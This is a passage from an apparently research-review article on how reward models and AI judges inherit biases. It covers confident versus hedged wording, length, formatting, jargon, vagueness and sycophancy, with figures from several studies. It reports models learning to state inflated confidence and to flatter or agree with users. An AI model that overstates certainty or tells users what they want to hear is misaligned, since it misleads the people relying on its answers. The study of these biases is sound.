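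The students in the main experiment learned by imitating whole answers, which is not how RLAIF works. A variant with DPO comes closer. The researchers first fine-tuned the student on text written by people, then used the large models only to choose between pairs of responses. The score was 5.2%, which suggests that preference labels carry less of a judge's taste than its written answers do. But this is a single comparison, and the score varied from 7.7% on Arena-Hard to 2.7% on AlpacaEval.

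Much of the judges' bias towards their students seems to be a preference for familiar style and layout, which human raters may or may not share. Recognition doesn't seem to explain the bias, since the judges did about as well as random guessing or worse when asked to identify their students' answers. A small text classifier identified which of three students had written an answer 82.4% of the time, so the answers did contain traces of their origin. When Li and colleagues had another model rewrite the answers to remove their style, the bias score for GPT and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. Removing the formatting had a similar effect.

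A judge can pass on a preference even when the student's text is unrelated to it. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) trained small student models to write made-up words or numbers, rewarding them with scores from a judge that had been given a preference for one animal. In 17 of 46 valid set-ups, the student's own preferences shifted detectably towards that animal. The shifts were small and rarely changed the student's answers. The judge and the student shared a base model in these runs, and the researchers detected no transfer when the judge came from another model family.

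### Values that reward models keep from pretraining

A reward model learns a great deal in pretraining, before it is trained on any preference labels. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, studied ten leading reward models built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They had each model score one-word answers to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They compared the ranks of words that psychologists associate with agency, such as "success" and "capability", and with communion, such as "love" and "friends".

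Reward models built on Llama ranked agency words higher than those built on Gemma did, while the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed for questions about the worst thing ever, as it should if the models value agency and communion differently. The differences were medium-sized, at about 0.4 standard deviations (Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43). On average, Gemma-based models had five communion words and no agency words among their ten highest-scoring answers, while Llama-based models had 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words.

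The difference was already present in the underlying language models. Llama 3.2 3B ranked agency words higher by probability than Gemma 2 2B did, in both the pretrained-only and instruction-tuned versions. So differences between Meta's and Google's post-training can't be the whole explanation.

Christian and colleagues trained reward models from Llama and Gemma base models with the same data and settings to see whether preference labels would erase the difference between them. With about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap narrowed early in training, then stopped shrinking about a third of the way through. In runs with 13,000 to 106,000 pairs from another dataset, the gap was smaller with more data, and mitigating it took roughly 100,000 pairs.

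But reward models built on Qwen still differed from both others after 100,000 pairs. Another team's Llama and Gemma reward models showed a large gap after more than 630,000, perhaps because that team's method was designed to preserve the base model's ability to generate text. Christian and colleagues also cite concurrent work by Murthy and colleagues (2026), who followed language models through RLHF and found that differences between base models narrowed but didn't disappear.

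These experiments are good evidence that a reward model's preferences don't all come from its labels. But they cover only a few values and mostly one-word answers, and the team's own reward models were small. Showing that a preference for confident or long answers comes from pretraining would require separate tests.

### How to identify the source

Researchers can give the same pairs of answers to a model before and after preference training. If it favours plain answers only afterwards, preference training is the likely source. They should also test a version with instruction tuning but no preference training, because otherwise they can't separate the effects of the two. A model fresh from pretraining may not follow a labeler's instructions, in which case researchers can compare the probabilities it assigns to different answers, as Christian and colleagues did. Even this model may be influenced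 by raters, because recent pretraining text includes answers written by chatbots that had already gone through RLHF.

Another comparison is to train reward models on the same labels but from different base models. Any difference in the results must then come from the base models or from how the labels affect them. Lee and colleagues did the reverse. They trained reward models on human labels and on AI labels, starting each from the same small version of PaLM 2, so the gap in accuracy between them doesn't come from different pretraining.

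The most direct test of a suspected bias is to retrain on edited labels. Suppose raters preferred the plain answer in 550 of 1,000 pairs that differ mainly in hedging. Researchers could reverse 50 of those 550 labels to make the split even, then train the same base model again. Repeating this with a second base model separates the influence of the ratings from that of the base model. The table gives invented results for how often each reward model scores the plain answer higher.

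| | Original ratings | Edited ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Base model X | 70% | 58% |
| Base model Y | 62% | 50% |

Here the edit lowers the figure by 12 points for both base models, so the ratings account for 12 points. Model X stays eight points above model Y whichever ratings they learn from, so that difference comes from the base model. Real results would probably not add up so neatly, since Christian and colleagues found that the base model's influence depends on the amount of preference data.

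The edit needs a control too. Reversing labels adds noise, and if plain answers are more often correct, it may train the reward model to give less weight to accuracy. Researchers could reverse the same number of labels at random in a second run and compare the two. They would also need to repeat each run, since training on the same data can give somewhat different results.

The equivalent experiment for an AI labeler would be to repeat its post-training with different ratings, which usually only its developer can do. Outsiders can more easily vary the prompt or remove one criterion from a rubric, but this tests only the effect of the instructions.

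A grader's preferences are even harder to trace when its training data is undisclosed. Li and colleagues note that this is the case for most language models, so an outsider often can't tell whether a judge and the model it assesses are related. If one model both labels the training pairs and judges the finished system, any preference reflected in its labels will also raise the system's score in the final evaluation.

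## Confident and hedged wording

Researchers can trace one bias from human raters to graders by studying expressions of doubt and certainty. A writer can add or remove these expressions without changing the answer, and researchers have measured how they affect people, reward models and AI judges. "I'm not sure, maybe it's Nouakchott" contains a weakener, which expresses doubt. "I'm 100% certain it's Nouakchott" contains a strengthener, which expresses certainty. "It's Nouakchott" is a plain statement, with neither.

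A preference for confident wording could be a dislike of weakeners, which would push a policy towards plain statements, or a liking for strengtheners, which would push it towards phrases like "I'm certain". Most of the evidence points to a dislike of weakeners.

### What human raters penalise

Tone can affect people even when they are looking for mistakes. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking and colleagues had language models write answers that varied in assertiveness and complexity, and found that assertiveness skewed the rate of factual errors annotators perceived. So asking raters to mark errors instead of choosing a favourite isn't enough to avoid the influence of tone. If raters overlook errors in confident-sounding answers, a reward model trained on their judgements will overrate those answers, even though every rater was trying to reward accuracy.

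Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, searched four preference datasets for weakeners (expressions of uncertainty) and strengtheners (expressions of certainty). The datasets were two from OpenAI, Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, and Synthetic Instruct GPT Pairwise. Weakeners appeared in 4.47% of the chosen texts and 5.02% of the rejected ones. Since every pair has one chosen and one rejected text, texts with a weakener were chosen about 47% of the time.

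Strengtheners didn't help either, appearing in 2.72% of chosen texts and 2.95% of rejected ones. In pairwise comparisons of the types of wording, raters chose plain texts 9% more often than texts with strengtheners. They chose texts with weakeners 8% less often than texts with strengtheners and 9% less often than plain ones. Zhou and colleagues conclude that raters are biased against doubt rather than in favour of certainty.

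The bias is small. Plain texts beat hedged ones in about 52% of pairs if "9% less often" is a relative figure, or about 55% if it is a difference in percentage points. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, these rates correspond to reward differences of 0.09 and 0.18.

Part of this difference may come from something other than wording, because the researchers compared existing texts that differed in many ways. They did not use counterfactual pairs, which are two versions of one response that differ, as far as possible, in a single feature. The three pairwise results also don't fit on one scale. If plain texts lead texts with strengtheners by about 0.09, and those lead hedged texts by about 0.08, then plain texts should lead hedged ones by about 0.17. On the same reading, the actual lead is only 0.09. Chance or differences in content between the groups could explain the mismatch.

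Accuracy is the most obvious of these differences. Zhou and colleagues also put 284 multiple-choice questions to nine models, mostly with prompts asking them to say how certain they were. Answers with strengtheners were right 53% of the time, while answers with weakeners were right 32% of the time. If the preference datasets follow the same pattern, raters who cared only about accuracy would still choose hedged texts less often.

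The datasets have two further weaknesses as evidence about people. The researchers found the markers using text patterns they had developed on multiple-choice answers, and these patterns may work less well on summaries and conversations. The name of the synthetic dataset also suggests that a model wrote its responses, in which case some of the "choices" may not be human judgements.

### Reward models

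Zhou and colleagues tested a reward model from OpenAssistant, an open-source project, that was trained on these four datasets. They paired questions such as "What is the capital of X?" with the first words of an answer, like "I think it's". The model gave plain openings an average score of 4.03, strengtheners 0.82 and weakeners −1.86.

The gap of 5.9 between plain statements and weakeners is more than 30 times the difference that fits the raters' choices. Read as Bradley-Terry rewards, these scores imply that a plain statement beats a hedged one 99.7% of the time. This comparison may overstate how much the reward model amplifies the raters' bias, because the two figures measure different things. The reward model scored fragments that stopped before giving an answer, and its training data probably contained few responses like that. Its scores for complete answers could be much closer together.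 The raters' figure may also be too low, because other differences between the texts can hide a preference about wording. If the texts had differed only in wording, people might have chosen the plain version more than 55% of the time.

The reward model's scores also don't match how far people trust an answer. Zhou and colleagues showed similar openings to 25 people and asked whether they would rely on the answer or look it up. The participants chose to rely on answers with strengtheners 89% of the time, plain statements 86% and answers with weakeners 10%. The reward model, however, scored strengtheners 3.2 points lower than plain statements.

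Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, avoided the problem of fragments by using complete answers from RewardBench. They added a prompt that asked for a confidence score from 0 to 10, then made two copies of each answer, one ending with a random score from 7 to 10 and the other with a random score from 0 to 3. The copies were otherwise identical, so any consistent preference between them had to come from the stated confidence.

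The researchers tested this on ArmoRM, a reward model built on Llama 3, and on a version of Tulu 2 trained with DPO, whose probabilities can serve as rewards. Both consistently favoured the high-confidence copy, whether RewardBench listed the answer as the better or the worse of a pair. A grader that rewarded accurate confidence would favour high scores on good answers and low scores on bad ones. When Leng and colleagues attached low confidence to the better answer and high confidence to the worse one, the models chose the worse answer far more often than they had without the scores.

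A confidence score at the end of an answer differs from a hedge in ordinary prose, but testing with scores provides evidence about inheritance that testing with natural wording could not. Leng and colleagues point out that preference datasets rarely contain responses with explicit confidence levels. Raters therefore can't have directly taught these models much about "Confidence: 9" and "Confidence: 2". The models may have generalised from raters' choices about other wording, or they may have learned in pretraining to associate high scores with good things. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

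### From reward models to policies

Leng and colleagues also compared models before and after preference training. On CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions, Llama 3 8B and Tulu 2 7B stated a wide range of confidence levels before this training. Afterwards, most of their confidence scores were near the top of the scale.

Higher confidence is justified if accuracy rises with it. To check whether it did, the researchers measured calibration error, the average gap between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. When Mistral 7B answered without reasoning first, ordinary reinforcement learning raised its calibration error on five of six datasets. But for Llama 3 8B, it lowered the error on four of the six, and accuracy rose on all four.

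Another of their comparisons better isolates the effect of the reward. In the ordinary run, no training prompt asked for a confidence score. In a second run with the same reward model, a quarter of the single-turn prompts did, so the reward model's preference for high confidence scores could affect training. Llama 3's calibration error was higher in the second run on five of six datasets. On SciQ, a set of science questions, it rose from 0.07 to 0.10. The model's stated confidence also stopped distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. A measure of this separation, on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, fell from 0.65 to 0.50.

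This is fairly direct evidence that training amplifies bias, since the two runs used the same reward model and differed only in whether some prompts asked for confidence. However, it concerns numerical scores on models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the reward models had learned from preference data, not from an AI labeler's judgements of hedged prose.

Zhou and colleagues also found that, among released models, the GPT-3 and Llama 2 versions without RLHF used more weakeners than strengtheners, while the versions with RLHF did the reverse. This could happen even if raters don't favour strengtheners, because most of the prompts asked for an expression of certainty. The choice was therefore mainly between weakeners and strengtheners, and the OpenAssistant reward model penalised strengtheners less. At most about 5% of answers contained any marker when the prompt only posed the question, and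 at most about 16% did when it also asked for step-by-step reasoning. The released versions may also have differed in ways besides RLHF, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the one with a shared reward model.

### AI judges in 2024

*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) introduced EMBER, the most detailed early test of AI judges. The benchmark uses answers that GPT-4 and New Bing gave to 2,000 trivia and search questions. GPT-4o added hedging or confident phrases to these answers without changing their content. A judge then received the question, a reference answer and one version of the model's answer, and had to mark the model's answer as correct or incorrect.

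Adding hedging phrases ("weakeners") to correct GPT-4 answers lowered GPT-4o's accuracy as a judge from 92.7% to 73.7%, and Llama 3 8B's from 95.0% to 47.8%. The main results table shows a 2.0-point rise for GPT-4 Turbo, but the separate results for the two sets of questions combine to a 3.2-point fall. GPT-4 Turbo's figures for correct and incorrect answers appear to be swapped in the main table. With that corrected, all five judges lost accuracy.

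The effect on incorrect answers matters just as much for training. The table below converts the EMBER results into the share of GPT-4's answers that each judge accepted as correct, with GPT-4 Turbo's figures moved back to where they appear to belong.

| Judge | Correct, plain | Correct, hedged | Wrong, plain | Wrong, hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 95.0% | 47.8% | 53.2% | 12.8% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 73.7% | 17.9% | 11.4% |
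| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.6% | 77.4% | 14.7% | 10.2% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 91.7% | 88.5% | 13.5% | 11.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 94.8% | 91.8% | 32.1% | 23.8% |

Every judge accepted answers less often when they were hedged, whether or not they were right. The extra rejections of wrong answers are correct verdicts, but they would be a problem if used as rewards. A policy that earned a point for each accepted answer would score higher by stating a wrong answer plainly than by hedging it, so it would have no incentive to hedge.

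EMBER also includes a test closer to an AI labeler's task, in which the judge compares a correct and an incorrect response to each of 823 instructions, in both orders. GPT-4o chose the correct response 93.3% of the time when both were plain, 88.3% when only the correct one had a weakener, and 90.9% when only the correct one had a strengthener. Llama 3 8B fell from 77.0% to 46.8% with weakeners and to 67.4% with strengtheners. Both judges therefore favored plain statements most and weakeners least, as OpenAssistant's reward model did.

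Wording had an even larger effect when the two responses differed less clearly in correctness. Llama 3 70B preferred GPT-4o's answers to those of the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo 58.6% of the time in a comparison where both, one or neither might be correct. After the researchers added weakeners to GPT-4o's answers, this fell to 22.8%, a drop of 36 points. On pairs with exactly one correct response, adding a weakener to the correct one had lowered the same judge's accuracy by 16.5 points. In RLAIF, one policy usually writes both responses, and they will often be about equally accurate, so the larger drop may better indicate how wording affects training labels.

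Some of the added phrases do more than express doubt. "I cannot provide a definitive answer" made up about 10% of the weakeners, and a judge could reasonably treat it as a refusal to answer. "Seems unlikely" made up another 7% and can easily turn a claim into its opposite. The researchers checked the altered answers by hand and corrected about 2% of those in the question-answering set. Still, a judge that rejects "I cannot provide a definitive answer, but it's Nouakchott" might accept "I think it's Nouakchott".

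### Whether judges exaggerate a human bias

The EMBER researchers also gave the question-answering task to nine people. Three judged plain answers, three judged answers with strengtheners and three judged answers with weakeners, with 100 answers in each group. Accuracy was 87.3% for both plain answers and those with strengtheners, and 87.0% for those with weakeners. The researchers conclude that people don't share the AI judges' bias.

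Comparing GPT-4o's fall of 19 points with the human fall of 0.3 exaggerates how much more biased the judge is than people. The 19 points apply only to correct answers from GPT-4, while the human sample came from the whole question-answering set, which includes wrong answers and answers from New Bing. A bias against hedges raises accuracy on wrong answers, which offsets some of the loss on correct ones. Over the whole set, GPT-4o's accuracy falls by about 10 points, from 89.6% to 79.7%, and Llama 3 70B's falls by only about one point.

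The human figure is also imprecise. Each group gave 300 verdicts, so chance could easily produce a difference of 5 points either way between two groups, and more if individual judges differed in strictness. The test is good evidence that GPT-4o reacted to hedges more strongly than these people did, but it can't show whether Llama 3 70B did. People also agreed with one another somewhat less about answers with weakeners than about plain ones, with a kappa (a measure of agreement beyond chance) of 0.68 compared with 0.79.

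Even a larger version of this test wouldn't settle whether AI labels amplify a human preference, because the people in it judged only whether a candidate answer matched a reference answer. Someone can recognise that "I'm not sure, but it's Neil Young" matches "Neil Young" and still choose "It's Neil Young" as the better response. Preference labels record that choice. Raters in Zhou's datasets chose hedged texts slightly less often, so a null result on matching doesn't show that the raters behind preference labels are neutral.

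None of the experiments described here had people and AI labelers choose from the same counterfactual pairs. Researchers would need that comparison to measure amplification by the grader.

### Tests of judges in 2026

Newer judges seem less likely than those tested in EMBER to choose a false answer because it sounds confident. In *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested three of them on 500 questions from TruthfulQA, a dataset about common misconceptions. A language model rewrote the false answers to sound certain and the true ones to sound unsure. Claude Opus 4.6 still chose the true answer 99.0% of the time, Gemma 4 26B 92.8% and gpt-oss-120b 92.4%. In the most similar condition in EMBER, where the correct response had a weakener and the wrong one a strengthener, GPT-4o scored 90.3% and Llama 3 8B 52.2%. The two studies used different questions, so these figures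 don't measure progress precisely.

The 2026 benchmark is demanding in that it gives every stylistic advantage to the false answer. But it is easy in other ways. TruthfulQA dates from 2022 and covers well-known misconceptions, so the judges could probably have answered many of the questions themselves. Their prompt also included instructions to focus on factual correctness and avoid bias. A judge could score 99% on this benchmark and still always choose the plain answer when two answers are equally true, which is when a preference for tone would decide the label.

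Yin and colleagues did not test the judges on the original wording, so it's unclear how many of the errors came from tone. A prompt warning the judges about confident wording roughly halved the errors of two of them, from 38 to 20 for gpt-oss-120b and from 36 to 18 for Gemma, which suggests that tone caused some of the errors. Claude's five errors didn't change. The warning may have helped partly by making the judges more careful in general. The benchmark had no human raters, so it can't show whether the judges were more or less biased than people.

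The rewriting was also uneven. In the only example the paper prints, the answer that was meant to be hedged says, without expressing any doubt, that nothing in particular happens to hair and fingernails after death. If many of the true answers were like this, the benchmark mostly compares confident wording with plain wording and would understate the effect of hedges. Hedges may have affected a separate test of false authority, in which false answers cited invented research. Claude scored only 78.8% on that test and Gemma 51.0%. In one failure the paper describes, the true answer ended with "not totally sure though". The fake citations are the more likely cause of the low scores, but the test can't separate their effect from that of the hedges.

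The way a judge reasons can also make it more sensitive to tone. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) tested five open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on pairs of summaries. They rewrote one summary to sound more assertive without changing its facts, then compared three judging formats. In the simplest, the judge gave a verdict and a short explanation. In the second, it assessed accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency before deciding. In the third, it wrote notes on these criteria with supporting quotations, then had to base its scores and verdict on those notes alone.

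| Format | Shift in verdicts towards the assertive summary |
|---|---|
| Direct verdict | 4 to 11 points |
| Criteria, then verdict | 8 to 14 points |
| Fixed notes, then scores and verdict | 0 to 2 points |

The judges were more swayed by tone when they assessed the summaries by criteria than when they gave a verdict directly. Tapwal and colleagues suggest that judges give assertive wording too much credit on criteria such as fluency. Between 50% and 70% of the explanations in the criteria-based format used language that matched the added confidence, such as praising a summary for precision when it only sounded more certain.

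Part of the difference between formats may come from ties. On summaries with the same content, judges declared ties for 71% to 84% of pairs with criteria and 82% to 94% with fixed notes, but almost never when they gave direct verdicts. So an assertive tone may often have broken a tie in the criteria format, whereas in the direct format it had to reverse a choice. Ties are the right verdict when the content is the same, but they give a reward model no preference to learn from, so the fixed notes might also leave developers with fewer usable labels.

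The models are small and older than those in the TruthfulQA test, and the paper gives no confidence intervals, so the exact figures may not hold for current labelers. The result is still relevant to rubrics, because a judge using one works through criteria in much the same way. A criterion such as "answers directly" or "avoids disclaimers" could have a stronger effect than fluency did, since it would penalise hedges explicitly.

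### When a hedge deserves a lower score

A grader that marks down a hedge isn't always biased, since an unnecessary hedge is a fault. In Zhou's test, people looked up about 90% of the answers that opened with a weakener, so a needless "I'm not sure" can make a correct answer almost useless to someone who wanted to avoid looking it up. InstructGPT hedged needlessly in its answer about the cannonball and the pumpkin, and a reward model would have been right to score that answer below a direct one.

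Whether a hedge is needed depends on how likely the answer is to be right and how much a mistake would cost. Suppose a reader gains 1 by relying on a correct answer, loses c by relying on a wrong one, and gains nothing by looking it up. Suppose also that readers rely on plain statements and look up hedged ones, which is roughly what Zhou's participants did. If the answer has a probability p of being right, stating it plainly is worth

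p − c(1 − p)

on average, and hedging is worth 0. The plain statement is better when p is greater than c/(1 + c). If a mistake costs as much as a correct answer gains, the threshold is 50%. If it costs nine times as much, as it might for a drug dose, the threshold is 90%.

By this standard, the models that Zhou and colleagues tested had some reason to hedge. Their answers with weakeners were right 32% of the time, so stating them plainly would have lost the reader 0.36 per answer at the 50% threshold. Their answers with strengtheners were right 53% of the time, which barely justifies relying on them when mistakes do little harm and is far too low when mistakes do serious harm.

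A grader that always scores the plain version slightly higher ignores this threshold, because it rewards plain wording equally for the boiling point of water and for a guess about an obscure capital. Results for correct and incorrect answers therefore need to be separate. A grader that penalises hedges only on correct answers may be responding to a real fault. But the reward models in Leng's experiment favoured high confidence on better and worse answers alike, and the judges in EMBER accepted fewer hedged answers whether they were right or wrong, which is hard to justify as a dislike of needless hedges.

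Human raters often can't apply the threshold either, because they don't know whether the answer is right. A rater who knows that water boils at 100 °C at sea level can see that the hedge is unnecessary, but on an unfamiliar medical question the same rater may see only that one response sounds more helpful. The preference label doesn't record whether the rater knew the answer.

Needless hedges and false confidence also harm people's judgment in different ways. Zhou and colleagues had people decide whether to trust an AI agent's answers in a 50-round trivia game. In one version, the agent hedged five correct answers during the first 20 rounds. Players averaged 66% in the rounds where its wording was unreliable, but 98% once its wording matched its accuracy. In another version, the agent gave five wrong answers with certainty. Players did better at first, averaging 76%, but reached only 86%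 later. They also began to trust hedged answers slightly more often, although all of those were wrong.

Each group had only 25 players, all in the United States, and the researchers excluded the lowest-scoring fifth as likely spammers. If the pattern holds more widely, raters who see one conversation at a time will notice the immediate harm from a needless hedge but miss most of the lasting harm from false confidence. Preference labels collected this way would then penalise hedging too heavily, even if every rater judged each conversation sensibly.

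## Length, formatting, flattery and vagueness

Length is harder to isolate than a phrase like "I think", which a researcher can add to an answer without changing anything else. A longer answer usually contains more information, and a rater who picks it may want the information. If raters choose the longer response in 60% of pairs, that figure alone can't show whether they prefer the length or the added information. Lists, technical terms and agreement with the user are hard to isolate for the same reason, since they also tend to come with other differences between answers.

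Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tried to separate the two with counterfactual pairs. They studied five features: length, structure (such as lists), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. People, reward models and AI judges all chose a response from each of the same pairs, a comparison missing from the studies of hedging.

### Rewriting a response twice

The simplest way to make a pair is to have a language model lengthen a response, then compare the result with the original. But the model may also fix a clumsy sentence or change the tone, and a grader could be reacting to that. Bharadwaj and colleagues used RATE (Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimators), which rewrites the response twice. GPT-4o wrote an answer, then a longer version of it, then a shorter version of the longer one. The two rewrites form the pair, so any polish that GPT-4o gives to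 everything it rewrites is in both versions and can't favour either.

Changes that happen only when a response is lengthened don't cancel. The researchers prompted GPT-4o to make the response longer without changing anything else, which isn't quite possible. In the paper's example, the short answer says that exercise improves cardiovascular health, strengthens muscles and reduces stress. The long one recommends at least 30 minutes a day of jogging or cycling and mentions cortisol, so it contains more information. It also changes "strengthens muscles" to "muscular fortification", and someone may pick the short answer simply because they dislike that phrase.

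The two versions in each vagueness pair are roughly the same length, but one touches on many aspects of the topic without detail, while the other explains a single aspect in depth. The appendix prints the wrong second prompt for structure, repeating the one for removing flattery. This is probably just an error in the appendix, but if the team used that prompt, its structure pairs may differ in more than structure.

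### Skew and miscalibration

Suppose there are N pairs. Let mᵢ be 1 if the grader prefers the version with more of the feature in pair i, and 0 if it doesn't. Let hᵢ be the same for the majority of human raters. Then

grader's skew = (1/N) Σ mᵢ

people's skew = (1/N) Σ hᵢ

miscalibration rate = (1/N) Σ |mᵢ − hᵢ|

Skew is how often a grader or a group of people chooses the version with more of the feature. The miscalibration rate is the share of pairs in which the grader and the majority choose differently. It does not measure whether a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy.

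The two can differ completely. Suppose people prefer the longer version in pairs 1 to 4 of a set of ten, and three graders judge the same pairs.

| | Prefers the longer version in | Skew | Miscalibration rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader A | pairs 1 to 4 | 40% | 0% |
| Grader B | pairs 5 to 8 | 40% | 80% |
| Grader C | pairs 1 to 7 | 70% | 30% |

Grader B has exactly the same skew as humans but is wrong about most pairs. Grader C is right more often, but it is the one that would push a policy towards longer answers. So skew is a more direct measure of inherited bias than accuracy.

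A miscalibration rate also needs a baseline. If a grader's choices had no relation to people's, the expected rate would be

s(1 − t) + t(1 − s)

where s is the grader's skew and t is people's. A grader and a group of people that each choose the structured version 90% of the time would conflict in only 18% of pairs, even if each ignored the content entirely.

### What people and graders chose

The researchers used 100 pairs for each feature. The questions for length, structure and jargon came from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. For sycophancy, the researchers generated questions that express an opinion, such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?" For vagueness, they used questions about language-processing research. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided the label. Three of the researchers judged vagueness, because the questions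 needed expertise, and online workers in the United States and Britain judged the other four features.

The graders were four reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, built on Gemma 2 and Llama 3, and three AI judges (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet). On average, the reward models conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of pairs, but the rate varied widely between features. The last column of the table shows the result of applying the baseline formula to the two skews.

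| Feature | People's skew | Reward models' skew | Miscalibration rate | Rate if unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | 89.5% | 89.5% | 12.6% | 19% |
| Length | 33.7% | 60.1% | under 44% | 53% |
| Jargon | 20.9% | 47.5% | over 50% | 49% |
| Sycophancy | about 50% | slightly lower | 40.6% | 50% |

The bound for length follows from the overall average and the other figures. The reward models chose the vague version about 61% of the time, far more often than the people did, and their choice differed from the majority's in over half of the pairs.

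Most of the agreement between reward models and people on structure comes from both choosing the structured version nearly every time. On jargon, the reward models agreed with people no more often than graders whose choices were unrelated to people's would. On sycophancy, the reward models chose the flattering version about as often as people did, but frequently in different pairs.

The AI judges differed most from people on length and vagueness. They also chose the sycophantic version about 75–85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time. These judges date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

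Part of the 39.4% comes from noise in the human labels. The paper scores agreement among the three raters as 1 when they were unanimous and two-thirds when they split two to one. The average for length was 71.9%, so only about 16% of the pairs got a unanimous verdict. Three raters choosing at random between the two responses would be unanimous 25% of the time, though the option of calling a tie lowers that figure. Another three raters would probably have reversed many of these majorities, so even a perfect model of human taste would often have conflicted with them.

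The skews are more reliable because they average over many pairs. After the team excluded ties and three-way splits, 89 length pairs remained, so the human skew has a standard error of about 5 points. The gap between people and reward models is 26 points, which is unlikely to be due to chance, although the result still depends on how GPT-4o lengthened the answers.

### Whether training magnified a bias in the data

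Bharadwaj and colleagues conclude that standard training magnifies small artifacts in preference data. Their main evidence comes from measuring the difference in a feature, such as the number of tokens, between the two responses in each pair and correlating it with the preference labels. Across the five features, the correlation averaged −0.12 with human labels and +0.36 with the labels of a strong reward model. For length, the correlations were −0.09 and +0.67.

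Amplification should strengthen a preference without changing its direction, so it can't turn a slight dislike of length into a strong liking. The reward model's preference for length therefore didn't come from the preferences of the people who judged these pairs.

The training data might still have contained a preference for length that these people didn't share. To check, the team examined 2,500 pairs from the Skywork collection, on which all four reward models were trained. Length correlated with the labels about as much as it did with the human judgements, so the sample shows no overall preference for long answers that training could have magnified. The same was true of vagueness.

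Jargon doesn't fit the theory either. When only one response in a training pair used jargon, that response won 54.4% of the time, but the reward models chose the version with jargon in 47.5% of the counterfactual pairs. Structure was the only feature the models chose more often than it won in their training data. Structured responses won 65.5% of the training pairs and 89.5% of the counterfactual ones. But people also chose the structured response in 89.5% of the counterfactual pairs, perhaps because a list stands out more when little else differs.

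The paper says that humans chose the winning responses in the training data, but this is wrong for most of the data. *Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) lists who labelled each part.

| Source of the label | Pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM, a reward model | 59,539 | 73% |
| GPT-4 | 8,504 | 10% |
| A rule about refusals | 6,709 | 8% |
| Human scores | 7,221 | 9% |

ArmoRM scored five responses to each prompt, and the highest- and lowest-scoring ones became the winner and loser. Under the refusal rule, a refusal won if the prompt was harmful and lost if it was benign. Skywork lists these pairs as human-annotated, but nobody had to judge which response was better. Even in the last group, annotators scored each response separately for helpfulness and other qualities, and the one with the higher helpfulness score won. The four reward models used a later version of the dataset,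 with about 77,000 pairs, after the Skywork team had removed some of the pairs ArmoRM labelled. Still, only about 9% of the pairs had human scores.

So these reward models learned mainly from AI feedback. They could have picked up human preferences through ArmoRM's and GPT-4's own training, but the labels also carried ArmoRM's quirks. Liu, Zeng and colleagues noticed that ArmoRM often scored responses from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model higher than those from 70-billion-parameter ones. They attributed this to a bias in ArmoRM and subtracted up to 0.1 from the scores to restore the order they expected.

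The base models are one of several other possible causes of the sign change for length. The Skywork team built two of the four reward models on chat models that Meta and Google had already aligned. These chat models could have favoured long answers before they were trained on any Skywork data, and Christian and colleagues' results on agency and communion words suggest that such a preference could survive that training.

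An overall correlation near zero can also result from opposite preferences in different parts of the data. About half of ArmoRM's pairs are maths problems, and the pairs that GPT-4 labelled come from a dataset designed to counter biases such as length bias. If short answers tended to win in those pairs and long ones in ordinary conversation, the two preferences would roughly cancel out. A reward model could still learn to favour length in conversation, and the counterfactual test used conversational questions.

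Length may instead have been correlated with a fault. Suppose wrong answers tend to be long, but the labels favour the longer of two equally correct answers. Long answers could then lose slightly more often overall, and a reward model that learned both patterns would still prefer the longer version in a counterfactual pair, where correctness is the same. The model would then be reproducing its labels faithfully, and the disagreement would be between those who made the labels and the people who judged the test pairs.

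Training separate copies of one base model on the human-scored pairs and on an equal number of ArmoRM-scored pairs would help to separate these explanations. The team retrained the reward models on counterfactual pairs, which reduced the models' skew on all five features (a later section covers this remedy). That shows labels can change these preferences, but not where the preferences came from. There is good evidence of a gap between graders and people, but not that training caused it by magnifying human choices, at least for length and vagueness.

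### Answers that agree with the user

For sycophancy there is better evidence about the human ratings themselves. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, studied 15,000 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness data, which people had labelled. They had GPT-4 compare the two responses on 23 features, such as truthfulness, assertiveness and whether a response matched the user's views. They then fitted a logistic regression:

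P(A preferred to B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

Here φ is 1 if response A has more of a feature, −1 if B does, and 0 if neither does. Each weight α shows how much that feature affects the choice when the others are equal. The regression on these 23 features predicted 71.3% of held-out choices. That is about as well as a preference model (also called a reward model) with 52 billion parameters, which predicted about 72% after training on the same data.

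A single feature changed a response's chance of winning by at most about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the top one. Truthfulness also helped. A 56% chance of winning corresponds to a reward difference of about 0.24, so humans do prefer agreement, but only modestly.

Some of it may not be sycophancy. The feature covers preferences as well as beliefs, and a vegetarian who asks for dinner ideas should get recipes without meat. The regression also relies on GPT-4's labels for which response was more truthful or more agreeable, so consistent errors in those labels would make the weights biased.

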